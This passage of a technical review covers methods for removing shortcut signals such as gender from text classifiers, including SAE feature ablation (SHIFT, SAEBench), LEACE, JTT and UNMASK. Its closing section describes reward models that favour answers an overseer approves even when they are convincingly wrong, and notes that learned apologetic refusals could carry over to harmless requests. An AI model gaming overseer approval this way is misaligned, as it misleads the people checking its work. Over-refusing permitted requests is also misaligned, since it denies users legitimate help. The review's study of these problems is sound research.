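| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% | 50.2% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 50.0% | 90.5% |

### Why the larger models needed retraining

On Gemma-2-2B, ablating (switching off) the gender features stopped the classifier from relying on gender but barely improved its accuracy on profession. Ablation alone accounted for 85% of SHIFT's accuracy gain on Pythia, but only 13% on Gemma-2-2B and 25% on Gemma-2-9B. The rest came from retraining the classifier after ablation. Retraining on the unedited representation would just reproduce the original classifier.

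With four groups of equal size, the first two SHIFT figures for the 2B model imply that the two rare groups, male nurses and female professors, averaged 71.2% accuracy and the two common groups averaged 74.4%. The worst group, at 43.7%, must be one of the rare ones, because if it were a common group, the other common group would have to be above 100%. The other rare group must then be at about 99%. The simplest explanation for this gap is that the classifier predicted one of the two professions far too often.

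Ablating a feature can easily shift a classifier's predictions towards one class. Suppose a pronoun feature adds 3 points in favour of "nurse" for women and nothing for men, and the classifier subtracts a constant 1.5 points to compensate. Setting the feature to zero removes the 3 points but leaves the constant, which pushes every biography 1.5 points towards "professor". Retraining resets the constant. Setting the feature to its training average of 1.5 points instead of zero would also fix the problem in this example.

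The retrained classifier reached 94.2%, so the information about people's work remained after the ablation. The poor score without retraining is therefore weak evidence against the choice of features. However, someone who edits a deployed classifier without retraining it may benefit much less than the Pythia result suggests.

The results for concept bottleneck probing are less favourable to feature editing. This method needs no SAE and only compares each biography with 20 keywords. On the worst group, retrained SHIFT beat concept bottleneck probing by 21 points on Pythia and by 6 on Gemma-2-2B, but was 1 point behind on Gemma-2-9B. Larger models may represent the keywords in a way that depends less on gender. If so, the biography test has become too easy to show what feature editing adds.

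### Choosing features with a sparse regression

CircuitLasso, the new method in the same paper, replaces SHIFT's estimates of indirect effects with an ordinary regression. It uses the SAE features of a single layer, such as layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B:

1. Average each feature's activation over the words of a biography, giving a vector f(x).
2. Fit a linear classifier a that predicts the profession from these averages, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero:

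$$\hat{a} = \arg\min_a \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i,\, a^\top f(x_i)\big) + \lambda \sum_j |a_j|$$

3. Have a person inspect the features with the largest weights and identify those related to gender.
4. Set those features to zero and use the same classifier, or retrain it on what is left.

On the 9B model, this took 107 seconds and selected 59 features, while SHIFT took 908 seconds and selected 71. These times exclude human inspection, which probably takes much longer than either computation, so the time saved in practice is modest.

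The penalty may also hide part of the shortcut. When two features carry the same information, a regression with this penalty tends to keep one and give the other a weight near zero. The person then never sees the second feature, and a retrained classifier can start using it. Gender agreement after retraining was between 50.5% and 52.8% on the three models, so any features hidden this way did little harm here.

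Small differences between the methods in this paper mean little, because some of its figures are inconsistent. On Pythia, CircuitLasso without retraining has a profession accuracy of 90.5% and a gender agreement of 50.1%. If the groups are the same size, these figures imply that no group could score below about 81%, but the paper reports a worst-group accuracy of 75.8%. All nine scores for linear probing are multiples of half a point, which suggests rounding or estimation. The SHIFT scores for Pythia are probably copied from the original paper, because they match its scores to the decimal even though the number of features differs (49 instead of 55).

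### An automatic score for removing shortcuts

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a test of SAEs. They wanted to know whether an SAE stores gender and profession in separate features, and a human judge would have made it too slow to compare hundreds of SAEs. Their measure became the spurious correlation removal (SCR) score in *SAEBench*, a set of eight evaluations:

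$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A_abl is its accuracy after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. A score of 0 means the ablation did not improve accuracy, and 1 means it raised accuracy to A_oracle. For the SHIFT figures without retraining, the formula gives 0.86 for Pythia, 0.13 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.25 for Gemma-2-9B. SCR never retrains the classifier, so it measures the effect of ablation alone, which worked poorly on the Gemma models.

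To choose features, the procedure trains a separate probe for the spurious signal. With w for the probe's weights and vᵢ for the feature's direction, each feature gets the score

$$I_i = (v_i^\top w)\,\big(\bar{f}_i^{\,+} - \bar{f}_i^{\,-}\big)$$

where the last bracket is the feature's average activation on texts with the signal minus its average on texts without it. The first factor measures how strongly the feature moves the gender probe, and the second how differently it behaves for women and men. The procedure ablates the k features with the largest absolute scores.

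The SCR procedure loses the main advantage of SHIFT, which needs no labels for the spurious signal z. SCR needs gender labels, as well as data in which gender and profession are not perfectly correlated. If the data contained only male professors and female nurses, a nursing feature would differ greatly in average activation between men and women, and could score as highly as a pronoun feature. Balanced data removes this difference. A high SCR score therefore shows that the SAE contains features whose removal helps, but does not show whether a person without labels would have found them.

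Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version closer to the original, which ranks features by their effect on the biased classifier and then has a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge which ones are unrelated to the intended concept. Scores before and after filtering with the judge had a correlation of 0.81. The judge's agreement with human ratings was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree.

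Without a judge, meaningless features can score well. On a related test that also ablates features chosen with a probe, an SAE with random, untrained weights did relatively well. About 9,000 of its features were active at a time, more than the 2,304 dimensions of the model's vectors.

### Which signal a classifier learns can change

The biased classifiers in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments did not always learn the expected shortcut. The table shows accuracy on balanced data before and after the best ablation the researchers found with any of their SAEs.

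| Model and professions | Gender, before | Profession, before | Gender, after | Profession, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor or nurse | 77% | 72% | 52% | 91% |
| Pythia-70M, architect or journalist | 86% | 63% | 53% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor or nurse | 64% | 86% | 83% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect or journalist | 69% | 80% | 94% | 55% |

On Gemma-2-2B, the classifiers relied mainly on profession, which left little gender bias to remove. The researchers therefore ablated profession features and measured how much the classifiers improved at recognising gender. This is a reasonable test of whether an SAE separates the two concepts, but not a test of debiasing.

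The original Gemma-2-2B classifier in the June 2026 paper relied more on gender, with 79.5% agreement. The training procedure may explain the difference. Karvonen and colleagues report that the shortcut's strength depended on the batch size, and that a high learning rate made both its strength and its direction vary. Gender and the intended signal fit perfectly confounded data equally well, so such incidental training choices can determine which one a classifier learns.

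### Where in the network the gain came from

Marks and colleagues ablated features at many places in Pythia-70M. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the professor and nurse task with fewer SAEs to see which ones mattered:

| SAEs used for ablation | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Standard SAEs, word embeddings and layers 0–4 | 88% |
| Standard SAE, word embeddings only | 86% |
| Standard SAEs, layers 0–4 | 84% |
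| Standard SAEs, layers 3–4 | 81% |
| Standard SAEs, layers 3–4, residual stream only | 79% |
| One TopK SAE, layer 4, residual stream | 90% |

A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the most active features for each token and sets the rest to zero. One such SAE did slightly better than 16 standard ones, so newer training methods make SHIFT much simpler to run.

The 86% from word embeddings alone is more surprising, because the model has not yet combined information between words and a feature can depend only on the word itself. Ablating such a feature resembles removing one aspect of words such as "she" wherever they appear. Most of SHIFT's gain on Pythia could come from something close to editing the vocabulary. That would make the task easier than it sounds, since many other shortcuts aren't tied to a short list of words. However, deleting gender words still left large gaps in De-Arteaga and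 colleagues' experiments, though those used 28 occupations and a different classifier.

### Results by SAE type and number of features

SAEBench trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, each with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features. Its SCR test used four pairs of professions with gender as the shortcut, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews with sentiment as the shortcut.

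On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs scored best at the usual levels of sparsity, and standard SAEs scored worst. Matryoshka SAEs learn general and specific features together in a hierarchy. SAEBench puts their advantage at 30–40% on some tests, including SCR, even though they reconstruct the model's vectors less accurately than TopK SAEs. On Pythia-160M the advantage disappeared. The researchers suspect that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less robustly.

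For most types of SAE, the SCR score fell as the number of features in the dictionary grew, though Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. The same decline appeared in a separate public collection of Gemma SAEs with up to a million features. It persisted when the researchers varied the number of ablated features, which suggests that it doesn't occur simply because ablating 20 features changes a smaller part of a larger dictionary.

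They tested ablations of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 features and used 20 for their main results, since a person could plausibly inspect that many. The ranking of the SAE types stayed much the same from 5 to 50 features but did not hold at 500. An advantage that exists only for small ablations still matters for SHIFT, which relies on a person reading each feature. It matters less if the features are chosen automatically using labels.

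### SAEs trained for one kind of text

Feature editing can switch off a concept only if the SAE has a feature for it, and general-purpose SAEs miss rare concepts. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites an earlier estimate that an SAE might need a billion features to reliably capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The paper proposes adapting an existing SAE to the relevant kind of text instead.

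For the biography task, they used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from a large public collection. They then trained all of Pythia-70M's SAEs further on this text and used them for SHIFT. They report a 12.5% increase in worst-group accuracy on Bias in Bios.

This result doesn't show that the adapted SAEs make a person's job easier. Muhamed and colleagues chose features by their effect on gender prediction in the balanced data, tried ablating between 1 and 200 of them, and picked the number that gave the best profession accuracy on held-out data. Their method therefore used labels for both gender and profession.

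SHIFT relies on an SAE trained on text in which gender and nursing occur separately. But text retrieved for its similarity to a few biographies may contain the same correlations as the biographies, and an SAE trained on it could then learn a single feature for both concepts. Any such effect was probably small in this experiment, given the gain.

### Signal left in the error term

SHIFT keeps the SAE's error term in the computation, so some of the signal may survive there. If the features account for 90% of the gender signal, ablating them leaves the other 10%. A retrained linear classifier can restore that remainder to full strength with a weight ten times as large, unless noise or a penalty on large weights prevents this.

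These errors contain information that the model uses. When Marks and colleagues removed them from the residual stream in their grammar experiments, the language model's performance collapsed. Removing them from the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Ablating a few features also destroyed performance on the grammar task, even with every error left in place, so the model needed both the errors and those features.

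SAEBench provides a more direct sign that the SAE's errors contain information about concepts. One of its tests tries to make a model treat Paris as a Japanese city while still associating it with the French language. Adding the SAE's error back after the edit frequently lowered the score by about 0.02. This small loss suggests that the error still contained some of the original information about Paris.

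CircuitLasso avoids the problem by giving the classifier only the SAE features and discarding the error. This also discards any information about the task in the error.

### Features that split a concept or mix two

The penalty that makes an SAE sparse can also give it awkward features. Suppose that "woman" and "nurse" correspond to perpendicular directions of length 1, g and n, and a biography contains one unit of each. An SAE could represent it in two ways:

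- With separate features for g and n, both have activation 1, for a total of 2.
- With a combined "female nurse" feature in the direction (g + n)/√2, the activation is √2 ≈ 1.41.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can perfectly reconstruct the vector for a female nurse using either separate gender and nursing features or one combined feature, but the combined feature has a smaller sparsity penalty. An SAE with room for another feature therefore reduces its training loss by learning the combined one, and does so on more examples if female nurses are common in its training text. Ablating this feature removes evidence of nursing along with evidence of gender, while keeping it lets the classifier continue to use gender as a shortcut.

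A related problem is feature absorption, which occurs when one concept implies another. Every actress is a woman, so an SAE can activate fewer features if its "actress" feature also encodes gender. Its "woman" feature then does not activate on that word. Someone who inspects the "woman" feature sees a sensible pattern and switches it off, but the "actress" feature still encodes gender. SAEBench gives the hypothetical example of a feature for words starting with "S" that activates on 95% of them and misses an arbitrary 5%.

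Larger dictionaries also split concepts into narrower ones, so a person has to find many features instead of one. The SAEBench researchers suspect that splitting and absorption explain why larger SAEs score worse on SCR. Absorption got worse with size for every type of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the types also differ in other ways.

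In Karvonen and colleagues' table, the best ablation for professors and nurses on Gemma-2-2B still left profession accuracy at 65%, whereas complete removal would give about 50%. Some of the profession signal must have been outside the ablated features, either in other features or in the error term.

### Signals that are suppressed but still present

A classifier whose answers no longer follow gender may still have gender in its representation. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri studied this in *Hidden, Not Deleted* (September 2026), using a network small enough to trace every signal exactly. The network compresses 16 numbers into 4 and then reconstructs them, so several signals have to share directions. In the hardest case, two signals, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions.

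The researchers trained the output layer to stop indicating B while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Training lowered AUROC from about 0.85 to 0.50, the level of pure guessing, so B appeared to be gone. Restoring a single number, the output's old bias, raised AUROC back to about 0.82. B had still been affecting the value computed for the output, but the new bias kept that value below the threshold at which the output becomes active.

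Their next experiment trained the whole network only to reconstruct the other signals. This weakened B so much that a linear probe's score fell to 0.51. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still scored 0.72. Adding a little noise to the representation reduced that to 0.51 as well, so the remaining trace of B was fragile.

After SHIFT, the classifier's predictions agree with gender about 52% of the time, which shows that it has mostly stopped using gender but not that the representation has lost that information. This is enough when the aim is a fair classifier that nobody will retrain. If someone trains a new classifier on the same edited representation with new confounded data, it could use any gender information that remains.

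The same study shows a limit of projection. A linear edit that removes B's direction also removes A when the two lie on one line. Fitting LEACE to B brought its AUROC down to 0.50 but more than doubled the error in reconstructing A, from 0.020 to 0.044. If the directions are merely close, a linear edit P can remove B and keep A intact, but only by stretching some vectors. With ρ for the cosine similarity between the directions, the largest stretch is at least

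$$\lVert P \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

This is 2.3 for a similarity of 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. Stretching amplifies whatever noise lies in those directions.

In principle, SAE ablation can handle opposite signals better. Feature activations are never negative, so an SAE can represent A and B as separate features with opposite directions, and ablation can subtract B's feature only when it is active. This works for texts that contain only one of the two signals, because when both are present they partly cancel before reaching the SAE. Samanta and colleagues did not test SAEs, and they caution that their results may not apply to language models or to signals that depend on each other.

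### No direct comparison with projection or reweighting

None of these SAE studies tests ablation against LEACE, INLP or group DRO on the same text data, so comparing feature editing with these methods relies on separate experiments. Karvonen and colleagues discuss INLP and LEACE as earlier work, but explain that they wanted to measure SAEs, not to improve on the best erasure methods.

The SHIFT tests use two professions and a perfect correlation. The LEACE tests on biographies use 28 occupations with weaker, natural correlations, and the group DRO scores come from MultiNLI and CivilComments. Because of these differences, a worst-group accuracy of 92.4% for two professions can't be compared with one of about 70% for toxic comments.

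The closest evidence is about detecting concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that probes trained on SAE features rarely beat ordinary probes. SAEBench also reports that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of its tasks. So if gender is labelled, there is little reason to expect an SAE to locate it better than a direct method would. Detection is only part of the problem, though, because an ordinary probe for gender can also pick up profession when the two are correlated in its training data.

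A fair test would be easy to set up with the biographies. Researchers could use the same small balanced set with gender labels to fit LEACE and to choose SAE features. They would then retrain each classifier on male professors and female nurses and compare how each does on its worst group. They could also refit the last layer on the balanced set to see whether either edit is worth making once such data exist.

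## When the shortcut is diffuse or has no name

In the biography experiments, somebody could name the shortcut and record it as "male" or "female". Other shortcuts are harder to label, either because they are diffuse or because nobody has identified them yet. A diffuse shortcut consists of many weak cues. For example, the nurses' biographies might come from a hospital directory with one writing style, and the professors' from university pages with another. Such a difference in style can be hard to capture in a label even if it is well known. An unidentified shortcut may be as simple as two exclamation marks that predict the class, but nobody can label it until someone notices it.

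### One label for many weak cues

Suppose the hospital style consists of 25 small habits, such as short sentences or the use of first names. Each habit appears in 60% of nurses' biographies and 40% of professors', independently of the others within each profession. A single habit predicts the profession only 60% of the time, but the rule "nurse if at least 13 habits are present" does much better:

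$$\sum_{k=13}^{25} \binom{25}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{25-k} \approx 84.6\%$$

If someone labels one habit and reweights the data so that it no longer predicts the profession, the other 24 together still predict the profession with 83.6% accuracy. If they label 12 habits, the remaining 13 still reach 77.1%, and balancing the 12 labelled habits jointly would require examples of all 8,192 combinations of those habits and the profession.

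A yes-or-no label for the whole style works better, but it removes only part of the shortcut. Suppose a reader marks every biography with at least 13 of the habits as "hospital style", and reweighting makes this mark equally common in both professions. Among the marked biographies, those of nurses still tend to have more of the habits than those of professors. A classifier flexible enough to use these differences can predict the profession correctly from style alone 73.4% of the time, so reweighting has removed only about a third of the style's advantage over guessing.

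If the 25 habits depend only on the website, recording the website would solve the problem, because balancing it between nurses and professors would balance all the habits at once. But the data must include some nurses on university pages or some professors in the hospital directory.

### Whether every word is a shortcut

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive reviews, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. They accept using the correlation when the goal is only to classify reviews accurately, but object to it when the goal is a system that understands how language expresses sentiment.

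They also model how such correlations get into a dataset. Suppose a word is equally common in positive and negative texts, but the people collecting the data discard a share r of the negative texts that contain it. Among the remaining texts with the word, the positive share is

$$p(y = 1 \mid \text{word}) = \frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

With r = 10%, the share is 52.6%. Collecting more data the same way doesn't bring it back to 50%, but makes the deviation easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues use a standard z-test with a strict correction for the 28,000 words in SNLI. In a two-class task with the same correction, a 52.6% share would become significant after the word had occurred about 8,900 times.

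Many words in SNLI fail the test, including common ones like "for" and "to" (linked with "neutral") and "there" and "near" (linked with "entailment"). To see whether these correlations affect a classifier, the researchers trained ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on SNLI and gave it single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly linked with it to the 50 words least strongly linked with it. The average predicted probability of the label differed between the two groups by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. This supports the idea that classifiers pick up diffuse shortcuts, though single-word inputs are very unnatural and a few strong words could account for much of the difference.

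Three replies from 2022 accept parts of this argument and dispute others. Schwartz and Stanovsky (*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, 2022) point out that after single words are balanced, word pairs can still predict the label. In their example, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, yet a model can memorise the four pairs and then misclassify "not very good". Balancing pairs, triples and so on up to whole texts would leave nothing to learn. They also argue that a default reading of a word is useful when the context is missing.

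Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to show that even unbiased data will almost always contain correlations between individual words and labels. In that grammar, adjectives and negations are both uninformative only if negation appears in exactly half of the positive sentences and exactly half of the negative ones. He proposes asking whether changing a word would change the correct label, a question that requires knowledge of the task to answer. Replacing "pizza" in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" may reverse it, so a correlation between "pizza" and positive reviews is more worrying than one between "amazing" and positive reviews.

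In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) use the same question to separate irrelevant cues, such as a film director's name, from cues that are necessary but not sufficient, such as "not". They report that removing a necessary cue from the representation significantly hurts performance, which is consistent with the damage LEACE did to BERT on MultiNLI.

Necessary cues are also harder to test. Joshi and colleagues checked reliance on word overlap with two sets of sentence pairs that have high overlap but no entailment, one from HANS and one from MultiNLI. RoBERTa-large got 56.2% of the HANS pairs and 93.6% of the MultiNLI pairs right, while BERT got 12.9% and 82.5%. Many HANS pairs depend on constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive, so a low HANS score partly reflects unfamiliar grammar.

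By these arguments, a statistical search for unnamed shortcuts will return far too many candidates, and someone will still have to decide which ones are irrelevant to the task.

### Treating a first model's mistakes as a group

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid the search. Their method, JTT, replaces the missing signal labels with the mistakes of an ordinary classifier:

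1. Train a classifier with ERM for a limited number of steps.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a new classifier on all the data, with each example in the error set repeated a fixed number of times.

In the made-up population of 1,000 biographies, a first classifier that uses only gender misclassifies exactly the 100 male nurses and female professors. Repeating each of them nine times balances the data just as well as gender labels would.

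Real error sets are much less pure. The table shows how well they captured the group on which ERM did worst.

| Dataset | Worst group's share of the training data | Its share of the error set | Share of the group that the error set caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

These figures imply that the error set on MultiNLI contained about 30% of the training data, and most of those examples were presumably just difficult. JTT's worst-group accuracy there was 72.6%, compared with 67.9% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO.

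On CivilComments, JTT reached 69.3%, almost the same as group DRO's 69.9%. But the error set was about 11% of the training data, which is also the share of toxic comments. The first classifier may have labelled nearly everything "non-toxic", in which case JTT mostly gave toxic comments more weight. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels alone does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

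JTT fails when the first classifier makes almost no mistakes. If all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, the gender rule is always right and the error set is empty. The error set is also empty if a large network has memorised its training data, even when the data contain many exceptions. JTT therefore trains the first classifier for only a limited time. Ravuru and Srivastava left JTT out of their CivilComments comparison because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the comments. Liu and colleagues got JTT to work on the same dataset, so Ravuru and Srivastava's first classifier had probably trained for too long.

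Wrong labels are also a problem, because mislabelled biographies get the extra weight meant for real exceptions. If 5% of the professions in the made-up population are wrong at random, the gender rule's error set contains 95 real exceptions and 45 mislabelled biographies.

JTT can be applied to diffuse shortcuts because it doesn't require knowing which cues the first classifier used. In the 25-habit example, though, a first classifier that counts habits makes mistakes on exactly the biographies whose "hospital style" mark disagrees with the profession. Giving those biographies 5.5 times the weight of the others therefore has the same effect as balancing the mark and leaves the same 73.4%.

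JTT also seems unlikely to handle a shortcut nobody knows about. Liu and colleagues chose the training time and the weight using a validation set with group labels. When they chose them by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below ERM's 72.6%. They acknowledge that someone therefore has to know the shortcut and define the groups, though labelling a validation set takes much less work than labelling the training data.

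### Clusters and environments

Another option is to cluster the representations and treat each cluster as a group. Ravuru and Srivastava describe a method by Sohoni and colleagues that does this before applying group DRO, but they object that the clusters have no stated meaning. Clustering should work when the shortcut is one of the main ways the texts differ. If they differ mainly by topic, the clusters will probably follow topic instead. A style that varies gradually may not form clusters at all.

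Other methods divide the data into environments. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) defines these as data collected in different set-ups, such as encyclopedias, news and social media. The classifier should learn only relationships that hold in all of them. Suppose women make up 90% of nurses and 10% of professors in one source, but 60% of nurses and 40% of professors in another. Knowing that someone is a woman then multiplies the odds that she is a nurse rather than a professor by 9 in the first source and by 1.5 in the second. Because the relationship changes between sources, the method treats gender as unreliable. If the figures were 90% and 10% in every source, it would treat gender as being as reliable as a description of the person's work.

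When the sources aren't recorded, a method by Creager and colleagues infers groups from an ERM model's errors. Liu and colleagues describe this as similar to JTT, so the method should have the same difficulty as JTT when the ERM model makes no errors.

If the shortcut has a name, a few labels make the task easier. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes Spread Spurious Attribute, a method that trains a model on a small labelled set to predict the groups, then uses the predictions in group DRO.

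### Rules proposed by a language model

Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, tries to name the shortcuts. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a one-line program that returns true or false. One such rule is true when the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise.
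2. The system merges duplicates and has a second language model check each program against its description, with rewrites where needed. This reduced 625 proposals to 172 on MultiNLI, and 1,695 to 223 on CivilComments.
3. It runs the remaining rules on the training data and keeps those that significantly predict a label, after correcting for the number of tests. The association has to appear again in a held-out part of the data. The ten highest-scoring rules go forward.
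4. It looks at texts where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong, and checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often than it does without the pattern.
5. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of texts, and the system confirms the rule if this significantly lowers the predicted probability of the associated label. The program checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the meaning is unchanged.

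On MultiNLI, nine of the ten rules passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The rule with the highest odds ratio (10.0) failed for both models. It requires a word like "always" in the premise and one like "never" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. But the edits lowered the predicted probability by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as the 7.9 points for the confirmed rule about negation. The rule matches only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

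On CivilComments, six of the ten rules contain identity words, and together they cover six of the eight labelled identities. "Male" and "female" are missing, perhaps because these words are less closely tied to toxicity. For comparison, Ravuru and Srivastava listed the ten single words most associated with a label. All ten were insults, so the list recovered none of the identities.

The editing test can miss cues that have close substitutes. On two sets of film reviews, the selected rules were lists of words such as "awesome" or "worst". None of the 13 testable rules was confirmed, and the average effects were under one percentage point. According to an appendix, the models had learned to ignore these correlations. A simpler explanation is that an edit has to preserve the sentiment, so GPT-4o can replace "worst" with another negative word and the classifier's answer stays the same. The test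 could miss a diffuse shortcut in the same way, since removing one weak cue leaves the others in place.

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that UNMASK can't find shortcuts based on topic or style, because no fixed true-or-false rule captures them. A rule can detect individual habits of style, but weak ones are unlikely to be among the final ten rules. Each habit in the 25-habit example has an odds ratio of 2.25, while the lowest odds ratio among the ten MultiNLI rules is 2.86.

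### Finding shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder

An SAE offers another source of candidates, since it supplies a dictionary of features before anyone has named a shortcut. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, use one for this purpose in a method called DIAL+, presented at the ICLR conference. They tested it on vision-language models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing its representation with those of short descriptions like "a photo of a celebrity with blonde hair". DIAL+ has three main steps:

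1. Switch off each SAE feature in turn for every image, and record the features whose removal changes the predicted class.
2. Find suspicious images, meaning those that lie far from the average of their predicted class or disagree with their nearest neighbours.
3. Select the features that most often change the prediction on suspicious images, and project their directions out of those images' representations.

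A version called DIAL starts from a description of the shortcut, such as "male" and "female", so comparing it with the other version shows how much naming the shortcut helps. The figures are worst-group accuracies. ViT-B/32 is a smaller CLIP model than ViT-L/14.

| Task and shortcut | No debiasing | DIAL (shortcut named) | DIAL+ (not named) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, gender (ViT-B/32) | 78.9% | 83.5% | 83.4% |
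| Bird type, background (ViT-L/14) | 31.9% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| Bird type, background (ViT-B/32) | 41.4% | 52.8% | 42.3% |
| Skin lesions, image artefacts | 42.2% | 68.4% | 65.5% |

The name often made little difference, but DIAL+ hardly helped on the bird photographs with the smaller model. Average accuracy was identical to two decimal places before and after, so the method seems to have changed very few predictions. Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that land and water backgrounds are too varied for a short description to capture, and that a concept like "land background" may need more features than a patch of colour does. Such backgrounds are the image equivalent of a diffuse shortcut, but their variety can't be the whole explanation, because they caused no such problem with the larger model.

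The first step is also poorly suited to diffuse shortcuts, because it removes one feature at a time. In the 25-habit example, removing one habit can turn a majority into a tie but cannot reverse it. No step checks whether a selected feature is irrelevant to the task, so DIAL+ could also remove real evidence that happens to mislead on unusual images. It is not yet known whether the method works on text.

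### What a human reviewer can recognise

In SHIFT, a person reads the features that most affect the classifier and rejects the irrelevant ones. This can reveal an unnamed shortcut even when the training data contain no exceptions to it, a case in which JTT has no errors to upweight. If a classifier relied on two exclamation marks, a feature for them would probably appear near the top of the list, and a reviewer could easily reject it.

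Diffuse shortcuts are harder to remove by editing features. Gender is a fairly compact signal in biographies, and removing it still took 55 features. A writing style could take many more, particularly if the SAE splits it into narrow features, and each might have too small an effect to pass SHIFT's threshold. Lowering the threshold means more features to read. A language model could read them, as in Wu and colleagues' method, but some of its judgements would be doubtful.

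The reviewer also has to recognise each feature as part of the shortcut. A feature for "née" is easy to connect with gender, but a reviewer who sees a feature for "to" is unlikely to guess that the word is slightly more common in neutral SNLI pairs. Choosing between keeping and ablating a feature doesn't work well for cues that the classifier needs but overuses. Negation is relevant to whether two sentences contradict each other, so a careful reviewer would keep a negation feature, and the classifier could go on overusing it.

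Feature editing is more promising if the language model has already combined the weak cues into one internal signal. An SAE might then have a single feature for, say, the style of a staff directory, and ablating it would affect all 25 habits. None of the SHIFT experiments tested a shortcut of this kind.

### When the label is someone's approval

Marks and colleagues developed SHIFT partly for a harder case. Developers often train language models with a reward that depends on an overseer's judgement of the model's answers. The reward is meant to encourage desirable behaviour, but it measures the overseer's approval, and Marks and colleagues worry that it may never distinguish the two.

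Here the shortcut is built into the label. Good behaviour and approval earn the same reward when the overseer judges correctly, but if the overseer approves a convincing wrong answer, the reward favours that answer. Reweighting can't fix this, because good behaviour that the overseer fails to recognise is never labelled as good. Erasing everything that predicts approval would also erase what predicts the reward. More careful experts could correct some labels, but only for answers they can judge.

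Feature editing could in principle help if the model had separate features for what the overseer will believe and what is true, and if a reviewer could tell them apart. The biography experiments are a small-scale version of this problem, made easier because reviewers can recognize a gender feature.

Preference data also contain simpler shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK's discovery and statistical steps on RewardBench2, a six-part benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. In the part on staying focused, nine of the top ten patterns concerned form rather than particular words, mainly the length and formatting of the rejected answers. Length also predicted preference in a part designed to be neutral, with an odds ratio of 2.0. The pattern was the use of headings for factual questions and a teacher-like opening for mathematics.

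Apologetic refusals in the safety part had the largest odds ratio, 161. Refusing may well be the right answer to a harmful request, so this cue looks more necessary than irrelevant. A reward model that learned to favour apologies everywhere would still fail on harmless requests. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model, so their results show which patterns are in the data but not whether a model uses them.

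In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant. Ravuru and Srivastava note that this could mean that the data contain no surface signal or that they contain one UNMASK's rules can't express.
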